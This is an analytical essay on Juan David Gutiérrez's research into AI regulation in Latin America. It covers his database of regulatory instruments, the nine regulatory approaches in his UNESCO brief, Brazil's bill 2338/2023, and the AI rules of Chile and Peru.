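# Juan David Gutiérrez on AI Governance and Regulation in Latin America

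## Gutiérrez and his count of Latin America's AI laws

Juan David Gutiérrez is a Colombian public policy scholar who studies how Latin American governments use and regulate artificial intelligence. He is an associate professor at the School of Government of the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, where he directs a master's programme in law, technology and digital society, and he holds a doctorate in public policy from Oxford. According to the St Antony's College profile *Juan David Gutierréz*, the bodies he advises on AI governance include UNESCO, three other United Nations agencies, the Inter-American Development Bank and the Thomson Reuters Foundation. He also belongs to the expert group of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international initiative on AI policy, and co-leads its work on algorithmic transparency in the public sector.

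Much of his work on regional data appears in Spanish, as reports, book chapters and talks. His work in English includes a brief for UNESCO, columns for Tech Policy Press and Verfassungsblog, and academic papers such as *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (2025), with David Stiven Peralta. Since March 2025 he has based most of this work at Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos (Systems of Public Algorithms), a project of his school that he directs. It maintains free databases of the AI systems that public bodies use, of the guidelines that govern officials' use of AI, and of the region's AI regulation.

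### Diagnosing before regulating

In August 2026, Gutiérrez and Sebastián Hurtado, a researcher on the project, offered the region's lawmakers seven considerations for debate, not as prescriptions, in *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (Gutiérrez and Hurtado, 2026). The first is "diagnosticar antes de regular" (diagnose before regulating). Under it, a legislature would start from documented problems in the use of AI systems, check whether existing law already covers them, and legislate only to fill the gap. Citing *Governing AI* (Gutiérrez, 2026), Gutiérrez's UNESCO brief on nine regulatory approaches, they argue that a broad and lax law can create a false sense of security without preventing or solving anything.

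Danielle Zaror of the Universidad de Chile gave the example of self-driving cars at the July 2026 webinar that led to the August report. Traffic law already contains strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, and that rule can apply to self-driving cars too. A legislator who focused only on the car's novelty would overlook the existing rule.

Gutiérrez's early columns on judges and chatbots show most clearly what he treats as a documented problem. He began with a Colombian case in *ChatGPT in Colombian Courts* (2023), on Verfassungsblog. Two months later, *Judges and Magistrates in Peru and Mexico Have ChatGPT Fever* (Gutiérrez, 2023) discussed a Peruvian judge who had cited ChatGPT in a child-support ruling. The judge had apparently asked the chatbot which calculation would divide the cost between the parents according to their means. He disclosed neither his prompt nor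 the answer, and left only a footnote with a link that nobody else could open. Gutiérrez criticized the secrecy and the judge's apparent ignorance of the tool's limits. The remedies he proposed were proportionate to these faults and did not include an AI law. He wanted the bodies that govern the courts to discuss which uses are acceptable, and judges to learn how language models work.

Gutiérrez's own data show why this advice is hard to follow. In a talk on algorithmic transparency, *Transparencia algorítmica en los Estados* (2026), he counted 721 AI systems operating in the region's public sector, 294 of them in public security and justice. He said that public registers of algorithms don't disclose costs, procurement, audits, results or effects. *Report of AI Repositories v. 2.0* (Gutiérrez, Castellanos-Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) examined 400 automated decision-making systems in Colombia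 and found information on results for only 23 per cent. A legislator who waits for documented problems may wait a long time because so little of this information is published. The other half of the diagnosis, finding out what the law already covers, is easier, and the regulation database helps with it.

### What goes into the database

The count covers regulatory instruments, meaning any binding rule or draft rule on AI, whether a law, bill, decree or resolution. They can come from any branch of the state, at the national or subnational level. Instruments remain in the count even if lawmakers have shelved, withdrawn or repealed them. National strategies and ethical guidelines are excluded because they are not binding. The team removed court rulings in May 2025 to build a separate collection of them, but the count still includes rules made by courts, such as a 2024 resolution in which Brazil's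 Superior Electoral Court regulated generative AI in elections.

The team works from public material. *Regulación sobre IA en América Latina y el Caribe* (Gutiérrez and Hurtado, 2025), the database's own page, lists the websites of legislatures and other public bodies, legislative repositories, press reports, academic articles and reports by civil society organisations. Researchers then code each instrument on a fixed set of variables, 35 according to the page and 26 according to the project's report on the same version. The threshold for inclusion is low enough that the collection contains a bill on high-school graduation plans in the United States Virgin Islands and a Brazilian bill on telemarketing calls.

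Version 3.1, with a cut-off of 3 July 2026, holds 716 instruments from 23 countries and territories. Brazil has 212, Mexico 126, Colombia 101, Argentina 95 and Peru 73, which together make up 85 per cent. Gutiérrez and Hurtado sort them by how much of each text concerns AI:

| Type | What it covers | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Central, general | General AI laws, each meant to govern AI across all sectors, and bills for them | 109 |
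| Central, special | Rules wholly or mainly about AI but limited to one topic, such as a criminal or labour reform | 268 |
| Complementary | Rules on another subject with a substantial part on AI, such as a data-protection law with a chapter on automated decisions | 166 |
| Implementation | Rules that authorise uses of AI in sectors such as health, justice or education | 91 |
| Incidental | Rules that mention AI only marginally | 82 |

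The fourth label is easy to confuse with an implementing regulation (*reglamento*), which is a government decree that fills in the details of a law and ranks below it. Peru issued one for its AI law in 2025.

One lesson Gutiérrez and Hurtado take from the table is that regulating AI need not mean copying the EU AI Act, a general law from 2024 with a risk-based approach, under which duties grow with the assessed risk of each use. Much of the regional boom consists of short, targeted rules that each deal with a single AI problem. The 2026 report calls these rules "surgical". One example is Colombia's 2025 amendment to its criminal code, which makes the use of AI an aggravating circumstance in impersonation. Laws in the special category outnumber those in the general category by more than two to one.

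Their other lesson is that the boom is not superficial, because AI is the central object of most instruments. The majority is modest, at 377 of 716 (53 per cent), though adding the complementary instruments brings the share to 76 per cent. It also depends on the coding. In the May 2025 version, which had only three categories, 353 of 572 instruments (62 per cent) were classed as central. Since then the total has grown by 144 and the central group by just 24, while the incidental group has shrunk from 94 to 82, so the team must have reclassified some older entries, presumably into the new implementation category.

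### The "tsunami" and its last six months

No year between 2007 and 2022 had more than 38 new instruments, but there were 156 in 2023, 216 in 2024 and 206 in 2025. At the July webinar, Gutiérrez described a regulatory "tsunami" that began in 2023, the year after generative AI came into wide public use, and has not subsided. The timing suggests that generative AI caused the increase, but Gutiérrez and colleagues had cautioned a year earlier that nobody had confirmed a cause.

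The database has 26 new instruments for the first half of 2026. That is a yearly pace of 52, a quarter of the 2025 figure, which is hard to reconcile with a wave that has not subsided. Late recording is the obvious possible explanation. Matching the 2025 pace would take about 103 instruments in the half-year, so about 77 would have to be missing from the database.

Older versions of the database allow a rough check. By 29 May 2025 the team had already logged 109 instruments begun that year, with next to no delay. It has also had to add few instruments for earlier years. Over the following thirteen months, its count rose from 207 to 216 for 2024 and from 155 to 156 for 2023. Judging by that record, a backlog of 77 would be unusual.

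But the team does not seem to collect at an even rate. The May 2025 version followed a sweep that added 232 instruments at once. No similar sweep appears to have preceded the July 2026 version. Universidad de los Andes, in *Sistemas de IA en América Latina y el Caribe*, announced more than 700 regulations on the project's first anniversary, around March 2026, which leaves room for at most fifteen net additions before July. Country totals have also grown unevenly. From May 2025 to July 2026, Peru's rose from 38 to 73 and Colombia's from 63 to 101, while Brazil's rose only from 203 to 212. Brazilian legislators, the most prolific in the region, may have slowed down, but a less thorough search of their records is at least as likely an explanation.

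Late recording probably explains part of the drop, but only a later version with a revised figure for early 2026 can show how much. For now, the data support a surge in 2023 and 2024 and a plateau in 2025, but they do not yet support the claim that the wave continues.

Gutiérrez also warned at the webinar that output on this scale raises doubts about legislatures' real "bandwidth" to discuss so many bills seriously, a concern that does not depend on what happened in 2026. The worry is reasonable with 423 instruments still pending, although the number of bills filed is weak evidence of how many are debated. The project's 2025 report allows a closer look at Colombia because it lists both bills and hearings. In May 2025, eleven bills centrally about AI were pending there, on subjects including lethal autonomous weapons, copyright in training data and compulsory robotics lessons. Since December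 2022, Congress had held ten hearings, forums and committee sessions on AI, three of which only installed a special committee. That is little discussion for eleven bills, though it does not prove that legislators failed to read them.

### How many became law

Of the 716 instruments, 423 are pending, 165 have been archived and 113 have been approved. The remaining 15 probably correspond to the small groups of withdrawn and repealed texts in the 2025 version. Gutiérrez and Hurtado point out that the region therefore has more than a hundred binding AI instruments, which tends to be overlooked in public debate.

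It would be a mistake to read this as a hundred acts of parliament. Only 644 of the instruments originated in legislatures. The other 72 came from the executive (58), the judicial branch (11) and autonomous bodies (3), and a ministry that writes a decree can usually also issue it. The published totals do not divide the 113 approvals by branch, but they do set limits:

- If all 72 non-legislative instruments won approval, legislatures approved 113 − 72 = 41 of their own 644, or 6 per cent.
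- If none of the 72 did, legislatures approved all 113, or 18 per cent.

The lower half of that range is more likely. In May 2025 the database held 473 bills and 76 approved instruments, only 21 of which were laws. The number of approved instruments has since risen by 37. Even if all 37 were laws, the total would be 58, or 9 per cent of the legislative instruments. This assumes that the coding has stayed comparable and that few of the approved resolutions came from legislatures, and neither assumption is certain. Pending bills may also still pass. Of the 278 instruments of all kinds that were either approved or archived, 41 per cent were approved.

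The 2025 figures show that lawmakers and officials had approved 22 of the 353 instruments centrally about AI (6 per cent) and 35 of the 94 that dealt with it incidentally (37 per cent). Most of the approved rules, 35 of 57, were therefore mainly about something else. A legislator who searches only for "AI laws" will miss most of the binding rules that mention the technology, which is a good practical argument for Gutiérrez's first step and for a database with such broad criteria for inclusion.

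### Why other counts are smaller

Fernández de Córdova, Forero and colleagues (2025), in *Desafíos regulatorios de la IA en Latam*, mapped the same field for the consultancy Niubox and counted 193 initiatives in 13 countries. Gutiérrez and Hurtado count more than that in Brazil alone. Different definitions explain some of the gap. The Niubox team counted only legislative initiatives that legislators introduced between 1 January 2021 and 15 September 2025, which excludes decrees and court resolutions. The team also sorted each text by whether its main purpose was to control AI, promote it or balance the two, which leaves little room for a telemarketing bill that touches on AI only in passing.

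Definitions cannot explain the whole difference between the two counts. In May 2025, before the Niubox cut-off, Gutiérrez's database already had 299 instruments centrally about AI in its five leading countries, all of which Niubox covers. A few of these are decrees or date from before 2021, but surely fewer than a hundred. Niubox also ranks Mexico and Argentina at the top, while Brazil accounts for about 113 of the 299 instruments in Gutiérrez's database. The most likely explanation is that the Niubox team searched Brazil far less exhaustively. Fernández de Córdova and colleagues, like Gutiérrez, found many bills under discussion and few laws in force. But in the foreword, Niubox's chief executive, Óscar Montezuma, describes a regional "tecnopánico" that favours control over innovation, a judgement that Gutiérrez and Hurtado do not make.

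Gutiérrez does not always use the broad definition. His UNESCO brief covers only national and supranational legislation that targets AI or deals with it substantially. It excludes subnational rules, executive and judicial rules, and rules that mention AI only incidentally. In version 3.1, these exclusions would remove 47, 72 and 82 instruments respectively. The groups may overlap, so between 515 and 634 would remain.

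Directorio Legislativo's *Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2026) groups countries by legislative stage instead of counting texts. It sorted 19 countries in January 2026, from those with neither a law nor a debate, through early and advanced debates, to those with a law and an implementing regulation. This method puts a country with a hundred bills in early debate in the same group as a country with one.

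## Choosing regulatory tools, with Brazil's AI bill as the example

Once legislators have diagnosed a problem and checked what existing law covers, they have to choose a tool. Gutiérrez's UNESCO brief sets out nine regulatory approaches for this purpose. UNESCO (2024) first opened a draft to public comment, and more than 100 submissions arrived from 36 countries and territories, including Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico. The final version came out in 2026, ahead of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. In it, Gutiérrez arranges the approaches from the lightest to the most demanding:

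| Approach | What it asks, and of whom | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Asks everyone who develops or uses AI to follow general values, without specific duties or penalties | A Philippine bill with six principles, such as accountability and transparency |
| Standards | Lets companies show that they meet a binding rule by following technical standards from specialist bodies | Article 40 of the EU AI Act |
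| Agile and experimental | Has authorities supervise trials of new systems under looser rules, in a "regulatory sandbox" | Article 19 of South Korea's AI Act |
| Facilitating and enabling | Commits governments to support research, infrastructure and training | Japan's 2025 AI Act |
| Transparency | Requires public bodies or companies to disclose basic information about their systems | A 2016 French law under which public bodies publish the main rules of algorithms behind individual decisions |
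| Adapting existing laws | Changes duties or penalties in a code or sector law that already applies | Colombia's Law 2502 of 2025 |
| Risk-based | Gives developers and users of AI duties that grow with the assessed risk | South Korea's rules for businesses that offer "high-impact" AI |
| Rights-based | Gives people enforceable rights against whoever uses a system to decide about them | Kenya's 2019 data protection law, under which people can have a fully automated decision reconsidered |
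| Liability | Makes violators face fines, damages or criminal penalties | Articles 99 to 101 of the EU AI Act |

These regulatory tools only loosely follow an order of severity. Principles alone bind nobody, because each person or company decides how to apply them and faces no penalty for ignoring them. Sandboxes and enabling measures create duties mostly for governments. Standards need a binding rule to attach to. Adapting an existing law is more a way of regulating than a level of severity, because an amendment can impose anything from a labelling duty to a prison term.

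Colombia's Law 2502, the criminal-code amendment on impersonation with AI, shows how the categories overlap. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, records such laws country by country. According to its *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), Law 2502 also requires a public policy against AI-driven identity fraud, with provisions on ethical standards, cybersecurity training, detection technology and algorithmic transparency. Gutiérrez lists the law under one approach, but it therefore draws on at least four others: principles, enabling measures, transparency and liability.

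Gutiérrez presents the nine approaches as tools that legislators can combine in one law or spread over several. He expects countries to add tools over time, perhaps starting with principles.

### How the EU AI Act combines them

The EU AI Act combines most of the regulatory tools. For example, a company might sell software for ranking job applicants, a use that the Act generally treats as high-risk.

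The company first checks Article 5, which bans practices of unacceptable risk. These include real-time biometric identification by police in public places, with narrow exceptions. The article does not ban ranking applicants, so the company may sell its product if it meets the duties for high-risk systems. It must manage risks, use good data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and design the software so that a person can oversee it.

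Those duties are general, so the company may not know how good its data has to be. Under Article 40, if it follows a harmonised European standard, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Article 57 requires member states to set up sandboxes, where the company can test the product under supervision and get advice on the rules before selling it. If the product includes a chatbot that interviews applicants, Article 50 requires the company to design it so that applicants know they are talking to a machine. The same article contains rules on marking synthetic content and disclosing deepfakes.

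Article 99 backs these rules with fines. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and up to €15 million or 3 per cent for breaching most other duties. For large companies the limit is whichever figure is higher, which is the percentage once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €2 billion would therefore risk a fine of up to €140 million for a banned practice and up to €60 million for most other breaches.

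The parts depend on each other. Without Article 99, the duties would be close to principles, and without Article 40, a small developer might not know how to comply. But every added tool needs somebody to run it. Article 40 is useless until standards bodies finish their work, and a sandbox needs supervisors who understand the product.

Gutiérrez gives two warnings about the toolbox. The first is that applying a single rule indiscriminately to all AI may be counterproductive, because AI is an umbrella term for technologies with very different effects. The second, which he also makes with Hurtado, is that a broad and lax law can create a false sense of security. The EU Act avoids the first problem, at least on paper, because it regulates systems for ranking job applicants more strictly than spam filters. A general AI law is therefore not necessarily the kind of rule he warns against. The second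 warning applies most directly to laws that consist only of principles.

### What Brazil's bill takes from Europe, and what it changes

Brazil's bill 2338/2023 is the most important attempt at a general AI law in the region, and Gutiérrez uses it as an example of the rights-based approach. He cites the text that Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced in 2023 (misprinting the bill's number as 2238/2023). In that version, articles 5 and 6 set out the rights of people affected by AI systems. Articles 7 and 8 cover information about a system's decisions, articles 9 and 11 cover the right to challenge those decisions and ask for human intervention, and article 12 covers non-discrimination and the correction of bias.

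The IPU describes the same bill as a risk-based framework inspired by the EU AI Act. The two labels are easier to reconcile once one looks at what happened to the text. The 2023 version let people contest a decision if it had legal effects or significantly affected their interests, whatever the risk category of the system. In December 2024 the Senate replaced that version with a substitute text, which splits the rights in two:

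- Everyone affected by an AI system, whatever its level of risk, has the right to know that they are interacting with one, to privacy and data protection, and to non-discrimination.
- Only people affected by a high-risk system have the right to an explanation, to contest the decision and to have a human being review it.

The bill's emphasis shifted from rights towards risk as it went through the Senate, and Gutiérrez's description fits the earlier text better. A legislator who wants to borrow from the bill should use the Senate text rather than rely on the article numbers in Gutiérrez's brief.

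The risk tiers come closer to the European model. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the bill classifies systems by assessing their impact on human life and fundamental rights. In a press summary of the approved text, Vilela lists excessive, high, medium and low risk. The bill would ban systems of excessive risk, such as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention and certain systems that predict crime. The weapons ban departs from the EU Act, which does not cover military systems.

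Under the Senate text, a company can be fined up to 2 per cent of its group's revenue in Brazil, with a cap of R$50 million per violation, so the maximum fine stops growing once Brazilian revenue reaches R$2.5 billion. The European fine is based on worldwide turnover and has no such cap for large companies. The Brazilian fine would therefore be a much weaker deterrent for the biggest technology companies, which presumably worry legislators most. The bill also provides for other sanctions, including suspension of a system, and these may matter more to some companies.

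Supervision depends on a second bill. The IPU notes that bill 2338 calls for a new regulatory authority, but according to Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026), a companion bill from the government would create the national system for regulating AI, known as SIA. This is likely because, under Brazil's constitution, only the president can propose laws that create bodies in the executive branch. If Congress passed the first bill without the second, Brazil could have detailed duties without a clear authority to enforce them.

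### Two years in the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate moved fairly quickly. Its special committee dealt with almost 200 amendments and approved the text after an agreement between party groups, and the full Senate passed it on 10 December 2024. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, lists four senators who voted against it. It also shows that the Senate archived seven other bills at the same time because the new text had superseded them. Some of the archived instruments in Gutiérrez's database may likewise have been superseded by a broader text rather than rejected on their merits.

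The Chamber of Deputies has taken much longer. Its special committee held twelve public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). In early June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, still hoped for a committee vote by 9 June and a vote of the full Chamber by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June the vote was postponed. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that the Chamber was still drafting its text and that Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. This makes sense procedurally, because a text that the Chamber amends has to go back to the Senate. In mid-July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would have to wait until after the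 autumn elections.

On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). It appears to have remained there in early December. On 2 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess on 23 December, with the 2027 budget among the main priorities (Grandi, *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*, 2026). If the AI bill does not pass in that time, it will be left to the deputies who take office on 1 February 2027.

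Meanwhile, deputies have been working on smaller bills. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved one on the rights of AI consumers, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The bill covers transparency, human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits against discrimination. Much of this overlaps with bill 2338. Gutiérrez's advice allows for spreading regulatory tools over several laws, but someone then has to make sure the laws are consistent, which will probably be hard with 37 attached proposals.

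### Should rights depend on risk?

A well-known weakness of risk-based laws is that they give people little protection from a system that a company or regulator has rated low-risk, even if the rating turns out to be wrong. For this reason, Fanny Hidvegi, Daniel Leufer and Estelle Massé of the digital rights organisation Access Now argued in 2021 that the EU should base its AI regulation on rights. They said human rights are "non-negotiable" and apply whatever the level of risk. Gutiérrez reports the argument without saying whether he agrees.

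The defence of risk tiers is mostly practical. Regulators have limited staff, and demanding logs, documentation and human oversight for every spam filter would use up their time on systems that rarely hurt anyone. I find this a convincing reason to tier companies' duties, but not to deny a remedy to someone a system has harmed. A law can vary the precautions companies must take in advance and still give everyone the same right to complain afterwards.

 

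Combining the two approaches therefore answers the objection, provided that the rights do not depend on the risk tiers. The Senate text meets this condition only in part. Suppose a landlord uses AI software to reject a prospective tenant, and the software does not count as high-risk. The tenant can demand to know that an AI system was involved and can complain of discrimination, but has no right under the bill to an explanation or to human review. Without an explanation, the tenant will find it harder to prove discrimination, which weakens the protection against it.

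Rights-based laws have thresholds too. Gutiérrez's main example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose obligations he describes as universal whenever automated decision systems process personal data. But Article 22, which he quotes, covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under the GDPR, the tenant would point to what the decision did to them. A risk-based law like the Senate text differs in practice because its threshold depends on how somebody classified the software beforehand, and a person harmed by the software has little influence over that.

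Brazil's general data protection law already narrows the gap by letting people request a review of decisions that affect their interests and are based solely on automated processing, but it does not guarantee that a human will carry out the review. Deputies could add that guarantee by amending a single article, or through the consumer bill, without waiting for bill 2338. Gutiérrez's first step, checking what the law already covers, should reveal solutions like this.

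### Does an unranked menu help?

Gutiérrez states that he endorses none of the nine approaches, and that citing a law or bill implies no judgement on whether it complies with international human rights law. The brief uses Brazil's bill as an illustration. This restraint is understandable in a text for an organisation with 193 member states, and a list of options has some value even without a recommendation. Legislators who know only the EU AI Act, and who may think they must either copy it or do nothing, can find seven or eight other places to start, most with a provision to read.

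Gutiérrez also gives more guidance than the disclaimer suggests. Besides advising legislators to diagnose first, he recommends flexible tools such as sandboxes, particularly when risks are low and human rights are not at stake. This implies firmer rules when risks are high or rights are at stake. He also asks legislators to consider whether their institutions can enforce the laws they pass.

Gutiérrez lists problems that deserve attention, among them sexually explicit deepfakes, mass biometric surveillance, unaccountable automated decisions and the neglect of linguistic diversity, but he does not say which regulatory tool suits each one. Some matches are fairly obvious. Deepfake abuse calls for a change to the criminal code, and linguistic diversity calls for public investment. Automated decisions are harder to match because transparency, risk-based duties and individual rights could all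 help, and a legislature with little time may have to choose among them.

The categories are also easy to mistake for a list of national models. *Lawmaking and Oversight*, an unsigned training handout based on the 2024 draft, pairs each approach with one country. It lists South Korea only under principles, but Gutiérrez uses the country's AI Act to illustrate four other approaches: sandboxes, enabling measures, transparency and risk.

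The most serious limitation is the lack of evidence about results. Gutiérrez's examples show what each provision requires. Some of them, like the Philippine and Brazilian bills, were not yet law, but others had been in force for years. France has required public bodies to publish the main rules of their algorithms since 2016, and Kenya has had its right to reconsideration since 2019. A legislator would learn more about these two tools from knowing whether French agencies publish those rules, and whether Kenyans have ever overturned a decision this way, than from reading the provisions.

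## Adapting European rules: the experience of Chile and Peru

Many Latin American bills draw on the EU AI Act. In his UNESCO brief, Gutiérrez warns lawmakers against isomorphic mimicry, which means copying foreign rules or institutions without the conditions that make them work where they came from. He takes the idea from *Building State Capability* (2017), in which Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock describe governments that adopt the outward form of successful institutions without gaining their ability to get things done. Copying Article 40 of the EU Act, for example, would not give a country the standards bodies on which the article relies.

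Gutiérrez would rather have lawmakers borrow methods. They could learn how other countries identified the problems AI had caused, brought companies, officials and affected groups into the debate, and monitored a law's results and revised it. Some of these methods transfer easily, since a public consultation needs far less administrative capacity than a risk-based regime. Monitoring is harder in a region where public bodies publish so little about their AI systems. Gutiérrez doesn't explain how to tell adaptation from mimicry. A practical test would be to ask which domestic body would carry out each imported provision, and with what staff.

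At the July 2026 webinar, Danielle Zaror assessed Chile's experience and Gianfranco Mejía of the Universidad Peruana de Ciencias Aplicadas assessed Peru's. Gutiérrez moderated the discussion and, with Hurtado, wrote the August report on it. Zaror spoke of "regulatory anxiety", the pressure on authorities to regulate after the EU AI Act whether or not they understood what they were regulating. Mejía saw something similar in Peru.

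### Chile's European bill

Chile published a national AI policy in 2021, after a consultation that was broad but limited to qualified citizens. The policy did not propose a general AI law. It relied on good rules for data protection, cybersecurity and digital government, and public bodies later added rules for particular sectors. Gutiérrez and Hurtado report Zaror's account of how some of these have worked:

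- A 2022 law lets labour inspectors examine the algorithms of delivery and transport platforms after a complaint. Zaror knew of no such inspection so far.
- The consumer agency told sellers in 2022 to disclose chatbots and dynamic prices, and banned designs that manipulate customers. Retailers resisted at first, but most now comply.
- A survey of government algorithms found that some of them allocated social benefits without people knowing or being able to complain. The state then created ways to appeal and to get an explanation.

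The benefits case is close to what Gutiérrez recommends, because officials documented a problem before they designed a remedy.

Members of Congress introduced a first version of the general AI bill in 2023, which Zaror considered technically weak. When it began to advance, President Gabriel Boric's government put forward its own text in May 2024, which adopted much of the EU Act's structure, with its own authorities and a graded scale of infringements. In 2025, the political scientist Julia Pomares wrote in *AI Governance in Latin America* that it could become law by the end of that year.

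Zaror criticised the text for taking its definition of an AI system from the OECD, which she said the technical community finds too broad and imprecise. The definition matters because it determines which software the law covers. Mejía, by contrast, criticised Peru's law for using its own definition instead of the OECD's 2019 version, which he prefers. The EU's definition is also close to the OECD's, so any vagueness would be as much a problem for regulators in Brussels as for those in Santiago. This seems more like a drafting problem than a failure to adapt European rules to Chile.

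Zaror also criticized the text for leaving compensation for harm to the general rules of the Civil Code. If an AI system in a public hospital wrongly sent a patient home, for example, special rules on the state's liability would already cover the claim, and a court would have to decide whether the new law displaced them. She said that the provision made the existing problem worse and showed the danger of importing rules without considering their local effects.

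Gutiérrez and Hurtado call the Chilean objections concrete examples of mimicry. The liability objection supports this claim better than the objection about the definition, even though the liability clause refers to Chilean law. The EU Act leaves compensation to other laws, including a 2024 directive that makes producers liable for defective software without proof of fault. The Chilean text borrowed the Act's structure without the directive, and has a general reference to Chilean law in its place.

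### Kast's replacement

The bill lost its main sponsor when José Antonio Kast succeeded Boric in March 2026. In July, Zaror said the new government did not want to continue with the text as it stood and enthusiasm was low across the parties. At the end of August, T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported that the government would replace the whole text within days. The science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called Boric's bill "incongruente" (incoherent). She looked to the United States and Singapore, whose rules she saw as encouraging investment and innovation. Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (2026) reported experts' warnings that the challenge would be to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected.

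The replacement took longer than planned. Corvalán's *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa Blanca* (2026) reported that on 22 September the government was still preparing it while Lincolao and a delegation studied foreign models in Washington. By early November there was a draft, but it had divided the government. Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) described technical, legal and fiscal objections from the finance ministry, the president's advisers and the ministry that handles relations with Congress. One concerned a proposal for 100 per cent accelerated depreciation, which would presumably let technology firms deduct the full cost of equipment at once and so reduce tax revenue in the first years.

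At about the same time, CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* reported that the bill was advancing and was meant to regulate each technology in proportion to its context and actual impact. This is close to a risk-based approach, so Chile may end up with a lighter version of the European model instead of abandoning it.

In the opinion column *Ley de IA en Chile*, Gandolfi (2026) argued that the debate should be about which model would both protect people and develop Chile's own AI capabilities. Switching from a European model to an American or Singaporean one does not settle that question. Light rules also depend on institutions. The United States relies heavily on private lawsuits and established sector regulators, and Singapore on well-resourced agencies that work closely with companies. Gutiérrez's warning applies to importing these models too, though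 he and Hurtado finished their report before the draft appeared and do not assess it.

### Peru's decree and the law beneath it

Peru passed Law 31814 in July 2023 without waiting for a strategy, becoming the first country in Latin America with a law dedicated to AI. The short law declares the promotion of digital talent to be in the national interest and lists principles such as privacy, ethical development and risk-based security standards. Mejía pointed out that it contains no concrete duties.

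Those came with the implementing regulation, a decree the government published on 9 September 2025. A first draft, in May 2024, covered only the public sector. A second, in November 2024, covered everyone and imposed requirements on companies that, in Mejía's view, went beyond what a law meant to promote AI could support. The final version is a compromise that also applies to everyone but requires more of public bodies.

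The decree sorts AI systems into three risk levels. It bans those of "undue" risk, allows high-risk systems with restrictions, and subjects the rest to general principles and rules. Public bodies must carry out an impact assessment for high-risk systems, but for companies this is voluntary. Deslandes (2026) writes in *Artificial intelligence*, an article for the International Bar Association, that the high-risk category includes systems for hiring and dismissing workers, which need human oversight, record-keeping and algorithmic transparency. The decree took effect on 22 January 2026, but it phases in duties between September 2026 and September 2030.

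Deslandes describes the 2025 text as an update to the law. Legally it is only a decree, and this makes it vulnerable. Suppose that an authority orders a company in Lima to keep records of how its software ranks job applicants:

1. Peru's constitution places laws above decrees. The president may issue decrees to apply a law, but may not contradict it or change its nature.
2. The constitution also provides that nobody has to do what the law does not require. A duty on a private company therefore needs a basis in a law.
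3. Law 31814 sets out principles and promotes AI. It does not require companies to keep records.
4. The company can therefore argue that the decree created the duty by itself, and that the duty does not bind it.
5. If a judge agrees, the judge can refuse to apply that part of the decree. Peru also has a special action, the *acción popular*, through which a court can strike down a decree for everyone.

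Mejía expects companies to use this defence once the duties apply to them. Gutiérrez raised the issue as a question at the webinar, and Mejía replied that the debate was recent and still open. The government has a reasonable answer for some duties. Congress included risk-based security standards among the law's principles, and record-keeping is one way to apply that principle. An outright ban would be harder to defend this way, unless another law already prohibits the conduct. Duties on ministries are safer because the executive can instruct its own agencies.

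Because the decree phases in its duties over four years, this uncertainty could last a long time. Peru's Congress could end it by writing the main bans and duties into Law 31814. This amendment would probably do more good than most of the nearly fifty AI bills Mejía counted there, a number he took as a sign of haste.

### Would a different order have helped?

Gutiérrez and Hurtado draw a lesson from the order in which the two countries acted:

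| Step | Chile | Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics guidance | Part of the 2021 policy; guidelines for the public sector in 2023 | Still missing as of August 2026 |
| National strategy | 2021 | April 2026 |
| AI law | General bill still in Congress | Law 31814 of 2023 |
| Implementing regulation | None | September 2025 |

They suggest that the sequence may affect how coherent the final rules are. Mejía went further, arguing that the lack of a strategy explains why Peru's decree contains so much that normally belongs in one. He also linked the lack of a strategy to disconnected technology investments, duplication and weak monitoring of AI's effects.

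The sequence matters less for the legal problem. Peru proposed a strategy for 2021 to 2026 but, as Pomares notes, did not develop it further. Even if Peru had approved the strategy in 2021, the decree would have had no firmer legal basis, because only a law can provide one. Peru would still have needed a fuller law.

Chile followed the recommended order but still ended up with a bill that its own policy had not called for. Pomares suggests that long and diverse consultations may have helped the AI strategies of Chile and Uruguay survive changes of government. Chile's 2024 bill did not survive the change to Kast's government. An early strategy helps coordinate public spending, but these two cases do not show that it leads to a better or more durable law.

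### Do targeted rules pass more easily?

Both countries have had more success with small reforms than with large ones. From this, Gutiérrez and Hurtado conclude that targeted rules advance and take effect more easily than general AI laws. Their examples are Chile's sector rules, Colombia's Law 2502 and Peru's Law 32314, which in April 2025 made the use of AI an aggravating factor in several crimes. Zaror says this is because much existing law already applies, as in her example of self-driving cars, so legislators only need to fill the gaps.

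Smart (2025), in *Analyzing a Charter of Rights and Institutions to Tackle Surveillance Capitalism*, records another example, a Brazilian law also from April 2025 that raises the penalty for psychological violence against women when the offender uses AI. But Peru passed a general law too, and Deslandes reports that El Salvador enacted an AI law in 2025. A list of approved laws cannot show whether special instruments are more likely to be approved, because the database contains 268 special instruments and only 109 general ones. If both kinds had the same chance of approval, there would still be about five special approvals for every two general ones.

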